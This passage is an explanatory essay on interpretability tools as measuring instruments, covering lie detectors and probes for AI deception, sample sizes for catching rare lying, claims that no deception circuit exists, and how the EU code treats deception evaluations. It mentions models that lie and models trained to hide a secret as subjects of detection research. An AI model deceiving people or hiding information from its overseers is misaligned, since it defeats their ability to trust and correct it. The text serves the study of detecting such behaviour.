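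Detecting rare behaviour also requires a large sample. If a model lies in one conversation in 1,000 and the detector catches 90% of lies, an auditor needs about 3,300 conversations for a 95% chance of catching at least one. With a false alarm rate of 1%, even an honest model would set off about 33 alarms in that many conversations, so the auditor needs another way to check whether each alarm is a real lie.

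A report that a mechanism is absent should also state what the researchers examined. If a search covered only the 10% of components and connections with the highest attribution scores, Barez and colleagues want the report to limit its claim to those, instead of stating that no deception circuit exists. They also warn against searching only a replacement model, such as one built from sparse features, because it can produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms. A mechanism missing from the replacement may still exist in the original.

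### The true mechanism or a useful instrument

Researchers disagree about whether an instrument must reveal a network's true mechanism or need only support prediction and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a fact about how well an explanation fits. Their definition requires a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities in the model and be falsifiable.

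The best argument for this position is that if nobody knows why a detector works, its past error rates don't show whether further training or an unfamiliar setting has broken it. The forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* attributes to the researcher Leo Gao the view that deeper understanding of mechanisms is what will carry over when models change.

Pragmatists judge instruments by results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues want researchers to choose tasks where success would advance a final goal, and to measure progress by behaviour on those tasks. Williams and colleagues add that a network need not have one correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, this is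 a failure only if the network has a single correct list of features.

The pragmatists' strongest evidence is that data seldom single out one mechanism, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed for small networks. Barez and colleagues describe two different accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a family of rules for combining elements. Researchers proposed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, and work in 2025 showed that both were incomplete. A realist can call this progress, but a developer who had to know the true mechanism before release might wait indefinitely.

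*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favors the pragmatist view but still requires pragmatists to use null models, because a result that looks useful can be an artifact. It requires realists to provide evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

Stating what a reading is for resolves part of the dispute. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts Borsboom's view that validity is a property of the instrument with Michael Kane's view that it is a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores. A probe might be valid for choosing which conversations a person should review, even if it actually detects disobedience rather than lying. The same score would not be valid evidence that the model lied, because lying depends on what the model represents as true. The realist demand is most compelling for claims of absence, which extend to situations nobody has tested. Even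 for these claims, researchers need only a well-tested causal account of the relevant part of the network, not a unique description of the whole.

### Instruments that are themselves trained

Probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalisers all learn from examples how to turn activations into readings. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that this changes the nature of measurement. The designer of a traditional instrument specifies in advance how its output depends on the quantity being measured, usually from a physical model, and treats departures from that relationship as errors. In a trained instrument, the training data and objective are part of the measuring procedure, so two systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

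Uncertainty limits what someone may conclude from a ruler's measurement, but in a trained instrument, doubtful choices about data and labels also help determine what counts as a reading. If a researcher labels every instructed falsehood as a lie, a reading of "lie" means whatever separated those examples from the others. Calibration on similar examples will repeat that labeling choice. Explanation tools may show which features produced a reading, but Žliobaitė points out that this does not establish whether the reading is a valid measurement.

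Another risk is that the people who use a trained instrument are often not the people who made it, and may not know its training data or where it fails. An assessor given a developer's ready-made lie probe would be in this position. An instrument's training history can matter. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, for example, became worse at reporting a secret after training on models that hid it.

Trained instruments can still be useful despite this argument, and Žliobaitė does not claim otherwise. A probe's arithmetic is fixed once training ends, and anyone can test it on new cases. But a standard for such instruments should require the training data, the labels and the reasons for those labels, as well as the error rates.

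### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does not require developers to measure a model's internals. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, but not reading activations. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a developer can assess deception without a lie probe.

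The code requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to a model, including its activations and gradients "as appropriate". Evaluations must also be reproducible, free of methodological flaws that could undermine the results, and informative about behaviour outside the test. The code lists adequate samples, statistical power and control of confounding variables as ways to show this. A developer who chose to submit a reading of activations as an evaluation result would therefore have to meet these general standards, but the code sets no miss rate or detection limit for such a reading.
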